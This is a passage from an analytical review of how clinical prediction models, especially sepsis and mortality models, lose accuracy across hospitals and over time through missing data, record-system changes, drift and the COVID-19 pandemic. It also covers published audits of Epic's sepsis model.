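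Health records offer similar clues, and the LiSep results may be an example. The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.746 in Boston and 0.844 in Amsterdam. When Tan and colleagues combined the two test sets, its AUROC was 0.860, higher than at either hospital. About 8.8% of the hourly records in Boston had a positive label, compared with 0.55% in Amsterdam, so ranking every Boston record above every Amsterdam one would alone give an AUROC of about 0.75. The model could probably tell the hospitals apart just from their gaps in blood urea nitrogen measurements. The combined AUROC is a poor guide to how well the model would rank patients within one hospital, which is what doctors there would need.

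### Outcomes that depend on local decisions

Some outcomes are harder to predict at a new hospital because staff partly decide them. Discharge from intensive care, for example, depends on the patient's health but also on free beds elsewhere and on who can approve it. Pardo and colleagues also tested a model that predicted whether a patient would leave intensive care within 48 hours. Its AUROC was only 0.716 on MIMIC-IV and between 0.552 and 0.651 on the other datasets. For this task, training a new model on local data worked at least as well as adapting the Boston model.

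*Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) found the same for admission to intensive care and the start of mechanical ventilation. A large model trained at one health system predicted both poorly at another until the researchers fine-tuned it on local data. This concept shift probably arose because decisions to admit or ventilate patients depended on local policy, bed supply and, during the pandemic, emergency triage rules.

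A model can fail at a new hospital even when both hospitals record the same inputs. *When Validation Fails* (2025) found this with a blood pressure model that used only shared variables and was tested in eICU. Simpler models may keep more of their accuracy when moved. They did in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which used data from Dresden and MIMIC-IV and found that complex models were best only when a hospital had a large dataset of its own. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compares five deployment strategies to examine how much local data a hospital needs.

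### Cleaned records and scores that nobody saw

Researchers clean stored records before they test a model. Rockenschaub and colleagues converted measurements to common units, deleted impossible values and excluded stays with more than 12 consecutive hours without a measurement. For sepsis, they also excluded 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals because those hospitals had no recorded cases. These choices were sensible for comparing models fairly, but a hospital that buys a model has to use it on patients with long gaps in their records. The models also might have performed worst at the excluded hospitals.

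Differences that remain after data cleaning can also make a model look worse than it is. In the Boston and Amsterdam data, the researchers inferred infection from antibiotics and a bacterial culture together. They used antibiotics alone for Bern, which had little or no culture data, and for eICU, where the culture data was unreliable. Some of the sepsis models' loss in performance may therefore come from the change in how sepsis was defined.

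Stored records also let researchers make predictions from a point in the stay that doctors couldn't have identified at the time. Pardo and colleagues scored the risk of death using the last 48 hours of each stay, when many dying patients are already visibly deteriorating. They caution that their high AUROCs do not show that the model could give early warning, because staff don't know when the last 48 hours of a stay have begun.

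No clinician saw the scores in any of these experiments, so the results can't show whether alerts would have improved care or just caused more interruptions. Acting on a score would also change the data. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops organ failure, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record even though it was useful.

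## Experiments on missing data across hospitals

When a model moves to another hospital, the patients, their treatment and the gaps in their records all change at once. Researchers therefore can't tell from a fall in accuracy how much of it is due to missing values, and no study has measured that share. Experiments that delete values from existing records, or limit a model to inputs that both hospitals record, provide indirect evidence. They suggest that some models are very sensitive to when staff take measurements, and that a model can fail even when almost no values are missing.

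### What common treatments do with a gap

The woman at Hospital B, who has a fever and a fast pulse, has no lactate result. Developers of a model that uses lactate can handle the missing result in several ways, and each requires an assumption about the hospital where the model will run.

The simplest method is to drop incomplete records and train only on patients with every input. This works if those patients resemble the rest, which is doubtful because sicker patients tend to have fuller records. A model built this way can't score the woman. One sepsis model in use gives no score when a patient's blood count is missing.

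Carrying the last value forward means using an old result until a new one arrives. This assumes that the target hospital retests about as often as the source hospital, and for similar reasons. If the source retests every six hours and the target once a day, the model will receive much older values at the target, with no indication of their age. The woman has no earlier lactate result to carry forward, so her missing value must be handled another way.

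Mean imputation fills in a missing value with the average from the training data. This treats an untested patient at the target hospital as an average tested patient at the source hospital.

Multiple imputation estimates the value from the rest of her record. The most common version first fills every gap with a rough guess, such as the median. It then takes one input at a time, predicts its missing values from the other inputs, adding some random variation, and cycles through the inputs several times. Repeating the process gives several completed copies of the data. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, made ten copies, trained a model on each and averaged the ten predictions. The method assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on recorded information, and that lactate has the same relationship to pulse, age and the other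 inputs at both hospitals.

A missing indicator keeps the imputed lactate value but adds a variable that marks it as unmeasured. This approach assumes that doctors at the target hospital order the test for the same reasons as doctors at the source hospital. Gradient-boosted trees, which accept missing values, rely on much the same assumption, because they send patients without a lactate result down whichever branch worked best at the source hospital. Developers may make this assumption without noticing.

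Few developers examine these assumptions. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of machine learning papers on clinical prediction. Of those papers, 65% mentioned missing data, 24% analysed how their treatment of it affected the results and fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites another review, which found inconsistent handling of missing data in prediction models in the United Kingdom.

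The best way to handle missing data may also differ between hospitals, according to *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which predicted bloodstream infections at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. It can change over time within one hospital too. Doctors in Leuven rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the model's inputs, after 2017, so its values were often missing. The study tested its methods only on Leuven patients.

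### Deleting values from the same patients' records

The effect of missing values is easiest to isolate when the patients stay the same. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* did this by deleting measurements from eICU records. It compared a model that used patients' latest values and trends with one that also used observation patterns (the timing and frequency of measurements). Its main measure was log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, so lower is better. Both models trained on complete eICU records, and the test patients came from other eICU hospitals:

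| Test records | Change in log loss from adding observation patterns |
|---|---|
| Complete | −0.004 (better) |
| Half of the measurements kept | −0.001 (no clear difference) |
| A quarter kept | +0.005 (worse) |
| Last 12 hours deleted | +0.018 (worse) |

For scale, adding trends to the latest values improved log loss by about 0.014 when a Boston model moved to eICU.

Retraining on records with the same share of measurements deleted restored the benefit of observation patterns, so much of the harm came from the mismatch between training and use rather than from having less information. But the model retrained on a quarter of the measurements had a log loss 0.018 higher on complete records. A developer therefore can't prepare for the sparsest hospital and expect the model to work well everywhere.

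Performance depended on when the missing measurements were taken, as well as how many were missing. In another test, the study deleted either the last 12 hours of measurements or the same number at random. Models trained in Boston performed worse when the recent measurements were deleted than when random ones were, by 0.007 without observation patterns and by 0.032 with them.

These figures show how fragile a model can be, but they don't measure how much of a real drop in performance between hospitals is due to missing data. This is because the experiments deleted values by computer, whereas doctors skip a measurement because of how the patient looks.

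### A blood pressure model limited to shared inputs

Another approach is to remove the gaps in the data and see whether the model still fails. *When Validation Fails* predicted intensive care patients' average systolic blood pressure, training on MIMIC-III and testing on eICU. It reported R squared, the share of the variation between patients that a model explains. A value of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a negative value means it does worse.

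With 22 inputs, R squared fell from 0.248 in Boston to −0.024 in eICU. Six of those inputs were unavailable in eICU, so the researchers filled them with the Boston medians. Filling gaps from the five most similar patients instead gave −0.004, and multiple imputation gave −0.016. The choice of method made little difference, perhaps because none of them can recover information missing from the database.

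The researchers then kept only 16 inputs that were almost always present in both databases, including age, heart rate, temperature and common blood tests, and trained on patients with complete records. R squared was 0.214 in Boston and −0.115 in eICU. Almost no values were filled in, so filling in missing data can't explain the failure in eICU.

The paper also concludes that the model with shared inputs did worse than the one with filled-in values, but its own figures don't support this. R squared depends on the typical error and on how much blood pressure varies among the test patients:

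R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance)

The shared-input model had a lower R squared than the 22-input model but a smaller typical error, 17.32 mmHg compared with 18.69 mmHg. The errors and R squared values together imply that the standard deviation of blood pressure was about 18.5 mmHg in the 22-input model's test and 16.4 mmHg in the shared-input model's test, so the two tests must have used different patients.

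Missing data could still have contributed in other ways. Keeping only complete records selects certain patients, and the eICU test set included 1,060 of an initial 5,000 people. The inputs were also averages over a whole stay. If one unit checks heart rate more often when a patient is unstable and another checks it every hour, identical patients will have different averages even when no values are missing. The shared inputs also left out drugs that raise or lower blood pressure, so the model could not account for differences in treatment.

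The researchers' experiments only weakly tested whether the model could be repaired. Recalibration raised R squared to only 0.024, but they fitted the correction to Boston patients, so the result doesn't show how well recalibration with local data could have worked. Giving more weight to Boston patients who resembled those in eICU left R squared at −0.141, which suggests that covariate shift was not the only problem.

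### How imputation affects different groups

An imputation method can hurt some patients even if it looks harmless on average. Jeanselme and colleagues describe three reasons why patterns of missing data differ between groups. Some people have less access to tests. Guidelines may call for a test only after symptoms typical of another group. For example, doctors may look for chest pain when a woman with heart failure mainly feels tired. Doctors may also measure something only when they expect an abnormal result.

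The 2022 paper proves that a natural way to fill gaps, using the average for the patient's own group, can be less accurate than using the average for all patients. Suppose doctors weigh members of one group only if they look underweight, and those patients average 55 kg. The group's unweighed members average 70 kg, and the recorded average for all patients is 75 kg. The group average is then off by 15 kg on average for the missing patients, and the overall average by only 5 kg. Developers can't tell from the recorded data which method is better, because that depends on the missing weights.

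The researchers then simulated 100,000 patients in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority group. When the minority had less access to a test, its AUROC differed by more than 0.1 depending on whether the researchers filled in missing results with the overall average or the group's average, while the AUROC for all patients barely changed. Missing indicators narrowed the gap between groups when doctors chose whom to test based on the result they expected. When poor access caused the missing data, the indicators made predictions worse for the minority, presumably because a missing result was then unrelated to a patient's health.

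In the same paper, the researchers also predicted death within a week from the laboratory tests of 36,296 patients in MIMIC-III. Overall and group averages gave almost identical AUROCs, 0.745 and 0.744. They then considered a hospital that gives priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among others when it used the overall average, but a larger share when it used the group average.

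In an experiment at one academic hospital, adding indicators for missing values to multiple imputation raised AUROC from 0.736 to 0.785. Of the methods compared, a version that also accounted for patient group had the smallest AUROC gap between Black and other patients but the largest between privately insured and other patients. The insurance gap matters for safety-net hospitals, where many patients lack private insurance, but the results may not hold at other hospitals.

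### Weekday models tested on weekend patients

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, proposed training a model to predict the testing process as well as survival. Their neural network takes each set of laboratory results in order, with indicators of which results are missing and the time since the previous set. It predicts how long the patient will survive, when the next tests will come and which tests they will include. All three predictions use the same internal summary of the patient, which the researchers hoped would depend less on any one hospital's practices.

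They tested it on 31,692 MIMIC-III patients by training on weekday admissions and predicting survival for weekend ones. Among patients who did well, those admitted at weekends had fewer kinds of test. They compared it with a model trained on an equal number of patients admitted at weekends, and measured ranking with the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times.

| Model | Difference in C-index from a weekend-trained model |
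|---|---|
| Learns to predict future tests | 0.011 |
| Receives the same inputs but predicts only survival | 0.011 |
| Ignores testing patterns | 0.016 |
| GRU-D, an older network that uses testing patterns | 0.020 |

The researchers conclude that ignoring testing patterns makes models transfer less well. The evidence is weak, since each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the worst result came from a network that used the patterns. At 30 days the new network looked better than the one with the same inputs, with a difference of 0.013 rather than 0.021, but this improvement is also within the noise. The mathematical argument for the design covers only very small changes in testing. Weekends at one hospital are also a mild test, because the laboratory and the record system stay the same.

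### Separate thresholds for patients with and without a measurement

A hospital could keep the same model but change how it reports uncertainty about patients with missing data. In September 2026, You and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, which turns a predicted risk into a set of possible outcomes. For a model that predicts death, the set can contain survival, death, both or neither. The set should include the true outcome for 90% of patients.

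The method starts with patients whose outcomes are known. Each gets an error score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave the actual outcome. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of death scores 0.2 after surviving and 0.8 after dying. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the set contains only survival for a patient with a 20% risk of death, and both outcomes for a patient with a 50% risk.

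One threshold for everyone can include the true outcome too often for patients with a measurement and too rarely for those without it. You and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group. They chose the measurement whose missing rate varied most among a set of hospitals that played no other part in the test. In eICU this was urine output in five of the ten test rounds and the highest bicarbonate level in the other five.

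The eICU data contained 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. The MIMIC-IV data contained 58,879 patients from six care units at one hospital. Three kinds of model predicted death in hospital from first-day records. The error in the table is the distance from 90% for whichever group was further off, in percentage points:

| Data and model | Error with one threshold | Error with two | Gain, patients pooled | Gain within single hospitals |
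|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| eICU, boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | −0.23 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | (one hospital) |
| MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | (one hospital) |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | (one hospital) |

The median gain in the pooled data was 1.9 points. Within single eICU hospitals, the gain shrank for all three models and became a small loss for boosted trees. That loss could be due to chance, since none of the three results within hospitals was clearly different from zero after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

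Pooling can make a method look better than it is because opposite errors cancel. In an example adapted from the paper, two hospitals each have 100 patients with a measurement and 100 without it. The table shows how many prediction sets include the true outcome:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement recorded | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Measurement missing | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 200 (90%) |

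The pooled result has no error, but the results at each hospital are off by 10 points for both groups. Errors cancelling out in this way explained most of the lost gain for logistic regression and about half of it for the neural network.

The reversal for boosted trees came from how pooling weights hospitals. Suppose 90 patients without a measurement are at one hospital, where 90% of the sets are right, and 10 are at another, where 70% are right. The pooled figure is 88%, which depends very little on the second hospital. If the hospitals are the same size and count equally, the figure is 80%.

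Two other results limit the method's usefulness. First, You et al. also grouped patients by predicted risk, which gave smaller errors across a wider range of missing measurements. Second, for boosted trees in eICU, the sets from the two-threshold method included death for only 16% of the patients who died, even though they included the true outcome for about 90% of patients overall. Setting thresholds by both risk and outcome raised the 16% to 91%, but 64% of all patients then got a set containing both outcomes, which doesn't help a doctor.

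### Training with hidden values

More recently, Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) prepared a neural network for missing data by hiding a random 25% of the recorded values and training it to reconstruct them from the rest (*Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*). The part of the network that summarises the patient received only measured values, so the researchers did not have to fill in the missing ones. They then trained the network further to predict outcomes.

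The network predicted death in intensive care in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees. The researchers also tested the network on a 2012 dataset with fewer inputs. After further training on that dataset, its AUROC was 0.786 for death and 0.770 for kidney injury. A network trained only on the 2012 data reached 0.782 and 0.773, so the earlier training brought almost no benefit. When the researchers left the network's summaries unchanged and fitted only a simple model on top, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.697, below the 0.748 that logistic regression achieved on the raw data.

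Xiang and colleagues describe the 2012 patients as a different population, but those records come from the same Boston hospital in earlier years, so the experiment tests a change in the available inputs more than a change of hospital.

*SHIFT* (2026) tested masked training on outside patients, using a cancer survival model trained with a varying share of its inputs hidden. It reports that this made the model more robust when many inputs were missing. With incomplete data, the C-indexes for lung cancer were still below 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The inputs were genomic, so the missing values did not come from a doctor's decision about whether to order a test.

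### Where missing indicators help and where they harm

Missingness indicators help most reliably when a model is used at the hospital where it was trained, as in the MIMIC-III results. They can also help at other hospitals if the training data cover many hospitals with different practices. Zhou and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which indicators are enough, but a hospital can rarely confirm that its records contain all of its doctors' reasons for testing.

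Observation patterns can do harm when doctors' reasons for taking measurements change. Catoire and colleagues predicted severe injury after high-energy accidents and noted that a measurement may later become routine. A recorded value would then no longer suggest that a doctor was worried. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns* cites two other 2026 studies. In one, observation patterns made models of death from sepsis transfer less well, and in the other they added little to predictions of kidney injury.

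Results can be mixed even when the hospital does not change. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) added missing-value indicators to a model of readmission among people with diabetes and reweighted patients by race. The mean squared error of the predicted risks improved from 0.231 to 0.213, but AUROC worsened from 0.648 to 0.640. The model flagged racial groups at more similar rates, but its error rates differed more between groups. Because the researchers made both changes together, the indicators may not be responsible for any of these results.

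All of these experiments used stored records, so there is almost no evidence on how these ways of handling missing data perform in live use. A value that appears in a stored record may also have been unavailable when the prediction was needed. If a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and the result arrives at 7:00, a score computed at 6:30 can't include it, but a researcher who goes by the time of the draw will treat the value as available. Jeanselme and colleagues also point out in their 2022 paper that introducing a model can encourage staff to collect more complete data, and the model would then be applied to records unlike those it was trained on.

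## Natural experiments when a hospital's data change over time

A sudden change inside one hospital can serve as a natural experiment, isolating a cause in a way that comparing two hospitals can't. If a hospital replaces its record software one weekend and a model's accuracy falls the next week, the software is the likely cause, because the building, most of the staff and the kinds of patients have stayed the same.

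Slow drift is less useful for finding causes. Over ten years, patients get older, treatments improve and doctors change which tests they order, so a researcher who sees accuracy fall can't easily tell which change caused it. But studies of drift do show what happens to a model that nobody updates.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, patients and behaviour. A routine update to the record software can change how it defines a variable. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask their doctors for tests. Hospitals documented more sepsis because insurers paid differently for it than for other causes of death.

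### A new record system in Boston

In 2008 the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data replaced its intensive care record software, CareVue, with MetaVision. The new software used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of each stay, because its curators shifted every patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to use the true years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019).

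They took 21,877 patients' first stays in intensive care and used the first 24 hours of data to predict who would die there. The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, each with a missing indicator and the time since the last measurement. For every year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. They did this once with the software's own codes and once after grouping the codes by hand into 68 clinical measurements, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC after the first test year:

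| Model | Original codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

When models used the original codes, accuracy dropped quickly after the switch. A model trained on CareVue records had learned to use heart rate from item 211, which was blank for every MetaVision patient. This is an extreme missingness shift, since nurses were still measuring heart rates but the values no longer reached the inputs the model relied on.

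The patients, treatments and years are the same in both columns, so the difference between them must come from the coding. For the random forest, grouping removed roughly four-fifths of the loss. The remaining loss of 0.06 includes any effect of changes in patients or care over the decade.

Even with yearly retraining, most models that used the original codes did not recover quickly, and GRU-D began to improve only after about two years of data from the new system. Grouping the codes automatically with a standard medical vocabulary helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but not the other two models. The usual test, which mixes all the years together and evaluates models on randomly chosen patients, would have hidden much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues tested the random forest this way, its AUROC with the original codes was 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when tested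 on later years.

A hospital that installs a model developed elsewhere faces the same risk, but installers normally match the codes first. The loss of 0.29 is therefore better read as the effect of skipping that step than as a typical loss.

### Slow loss of calibration in veterans' hospitals

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven types of model that predicted kidney injury beginning in hospital and death within 30 days of admission, using data from US veterans' hospitals. All of them lost calibration over time, although they still ranked patients about as well as before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the kidney injury models, trained on admissions from 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012, kept an AUROC of around 0.75 but increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same years, the share of patients with kidney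 injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

A falling event rate can worsen a model's calibration without changing how it ranks patients. If nothing else had changed, the formula for label shift would lower every patient's odds by about a fifth, so a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 16.5%, but the patients would stay in the same order. The software change in Boston was more damaging because it removed the information that separated sick patients from healthier ones, which no adjustment to the final risks could have restored.

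The veterans were also older by the end, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their use of various drugs had risen. Davis found that the kidney injury models diverged when the links between inputs and outcome were changing, which suggests some concept shift as well. Random forests and neural networks generally lost less calibration than regression models.

EuroSCORE, a model of death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. The actual risk for a given set of inputs must therefore have fallen, perhaps because surgery became safer or because hospitals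 began recording risk factors more thoroughly.

Drift can also worsen a model's ranking of patients by risk and its overall accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study, followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia from 2014 to 2023 and found that accuracy and calibration worsened in all three, most for readmission. Recalibration stabilized the calibration of the death and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy.

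In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%. Of every 100 patients, about 11 had sepsis. Compared with its performance on patients from 2008 to 2010, the model missed about one more of those 11 and raised about seven more false alarms among the other 89.

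Many changes in the inputs are too small to matter, even when a statistical test detects them. Between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022, the average heart rate in MIMIC-IV fell from 84.9 to 83.9 beats per minute. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) presents this as evidence of drift. With about 40,000 stays, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, but one beat per minute would hardly alter anyone's predicted risk. A change in breathing rates could matter more. The average barely moved, but the standard deviation fell from 5.7 to 4.2 breaths per minute, perhaps because staff recorded the rate differently.

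### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

The best-known sudden change is the arrival of COVID-19. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, described the alerts as spurious. According to them, the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The change in that relationship would be concept shift, because fevers that once suggested a bacterial infection were now often caused by a virus.

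Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the same model at Michigan and three other hospital groups. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, used a threshold score of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
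|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. But even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day at three weeks must have come from additional patients with high scores.

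Those patients may really have had sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the letter about Michigan does not report how many alerts were wrong. When a condition becomes more common, the number of alerts can rise and a larger share of them can be correct. If 20% of patients had the condition instead of 7%, the hypothetical alert described earlier would flag 2,000 of 10,000 patients instead of 1,350, and 60% of its alerts would be correct instead of 31%.

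COVID-19 often causes sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts from March 2020 to November 2022. Among patients who tested positive for the virus, 28.2% had sepsis associated with it, and in the first three months of the study a third of the patients with this sepsis died. Some of the extra alerts in spring 2020 were therefore probably correct.

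A correct sepsis alert can still be a nuisance. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to these alerts around bacterial infection, and that response may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Overstretched staff also have less time for any alert. Michigan's decision may have been sensible whether or not the model had become less accurate.

### Large changes that left the ranking intact

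Other models showed little measurable decline in performance during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on data from earlier years, then tested the six models on patients up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year.

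Alerts nevertheless became more common at the community hospital, as its sepsis model shows:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

Here the extra alerts were mostly false, because sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic. The researchers link it to longer records, since patients stayed longer and staff entered more observations per patient. Records also grew at the specialist hospital, but the share of patients with a sepsis alert there was 12.8% in both 2019 and 2021.

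Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other hospital, but not for kidney injury at either. The researchers suspect that the labels explain this pattern, because they identified sepsis and delirium from billing codes, which change with coding policy, and kidney injury from standard criteria based on laboratory values. They also estimated whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm, and found no significant change between years.

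These results are less reassuring about early warning because the researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record could already contain signs of the illness and its treatment. They did so because billing codes don't show when an illness began. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which developed the models.

A much larger American study also found that a model's ranking of patients by risk stayed stable. The Veterans Health Administration gives more than 5 million primary care patients a score for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, calculated the score for each December from 2016 to 2020. Nineteen inputs had changed markedly by 2020, mostly with the pandemic, when patients made fewer office visits and used telehealth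 more. AUROC stayed stable, but calibration worsened among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

The positive predictive value for the top tenth of patients fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives a year. Almost all of this follows from the outcome becoming rarer. When a health system always flags a tenth of its patients,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / 0.10

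Sensitivity was about 48% in both the first and last years, so the fall in prevalence from 3.8% to 3.0% is enough to lower the positive predictive value from about 18% to about 14%.

### Changes that happen together

The veterans' study also shows how hard it is to attribute a drop in performance to a particular cause, even one as abrupt as a pandemic. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 to measure slow drift and 2019 with 2020 to measure the effect of the pandemic. The largest yearly drop in positive predictive value fell between those two periods, from 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. Outcomes for the later group ran only to March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected just the last few weeks, and something else probably contributed to the drop.

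The inputs also changed together. A patient who skips a visit has no blood test either, so fewer visits mean more missing results. When the researchers retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, performance fell just as much. The pandemic may also have changed the outcome directly, by keeping people with a given level of illness out of hospital.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on missing data. It followed four systems in daily use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds.

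| System | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcomes, predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

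For the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while AUROC barely changed. A growing share of their inputs was also missing at the time of prediction, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing or late, but was almost unrelated to changes in patients' demographics. In the Boston software change, by contrast, a large share of the inputs disappeared at once and the ranking of patients also became much worse.

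Kopanitsa treats these links as associations because something else could have both increased missing inputs and worsened calibration. The systems were also in live use, so staff who acted on correct warnings may have changed the measured calibration. The study doesn't name the systems or their vendors, so outsiders can't check what else changed at the organisation during those months.

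## Audits of sepsis alerts in use

Outside researchers have tested Epic's sepsis model on more patient visits than any other Epic model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers studies published up to August 2025 and includes results from 922,754 visits for the sepsis model's first version alone.

Most of these studies are audits, meaning they use the scores that the live program computed for real patients from whatever results were available at the time.

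### The first Epic model at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital, and the company reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published results from 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients it flagged.

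Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Dutta and colleagues mention another study that also used diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83. Because codes don't show when sepsis began, a test based on them can count a high score as a correct prediction even if it came after the diagnosis.

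The first version was especially likely to benefit from this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the first version's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues describe a later study from Michigan in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began.

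### Nine hospitals with different patients

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on more than 800,000 visits at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital:

| Hospital | Visits | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
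|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
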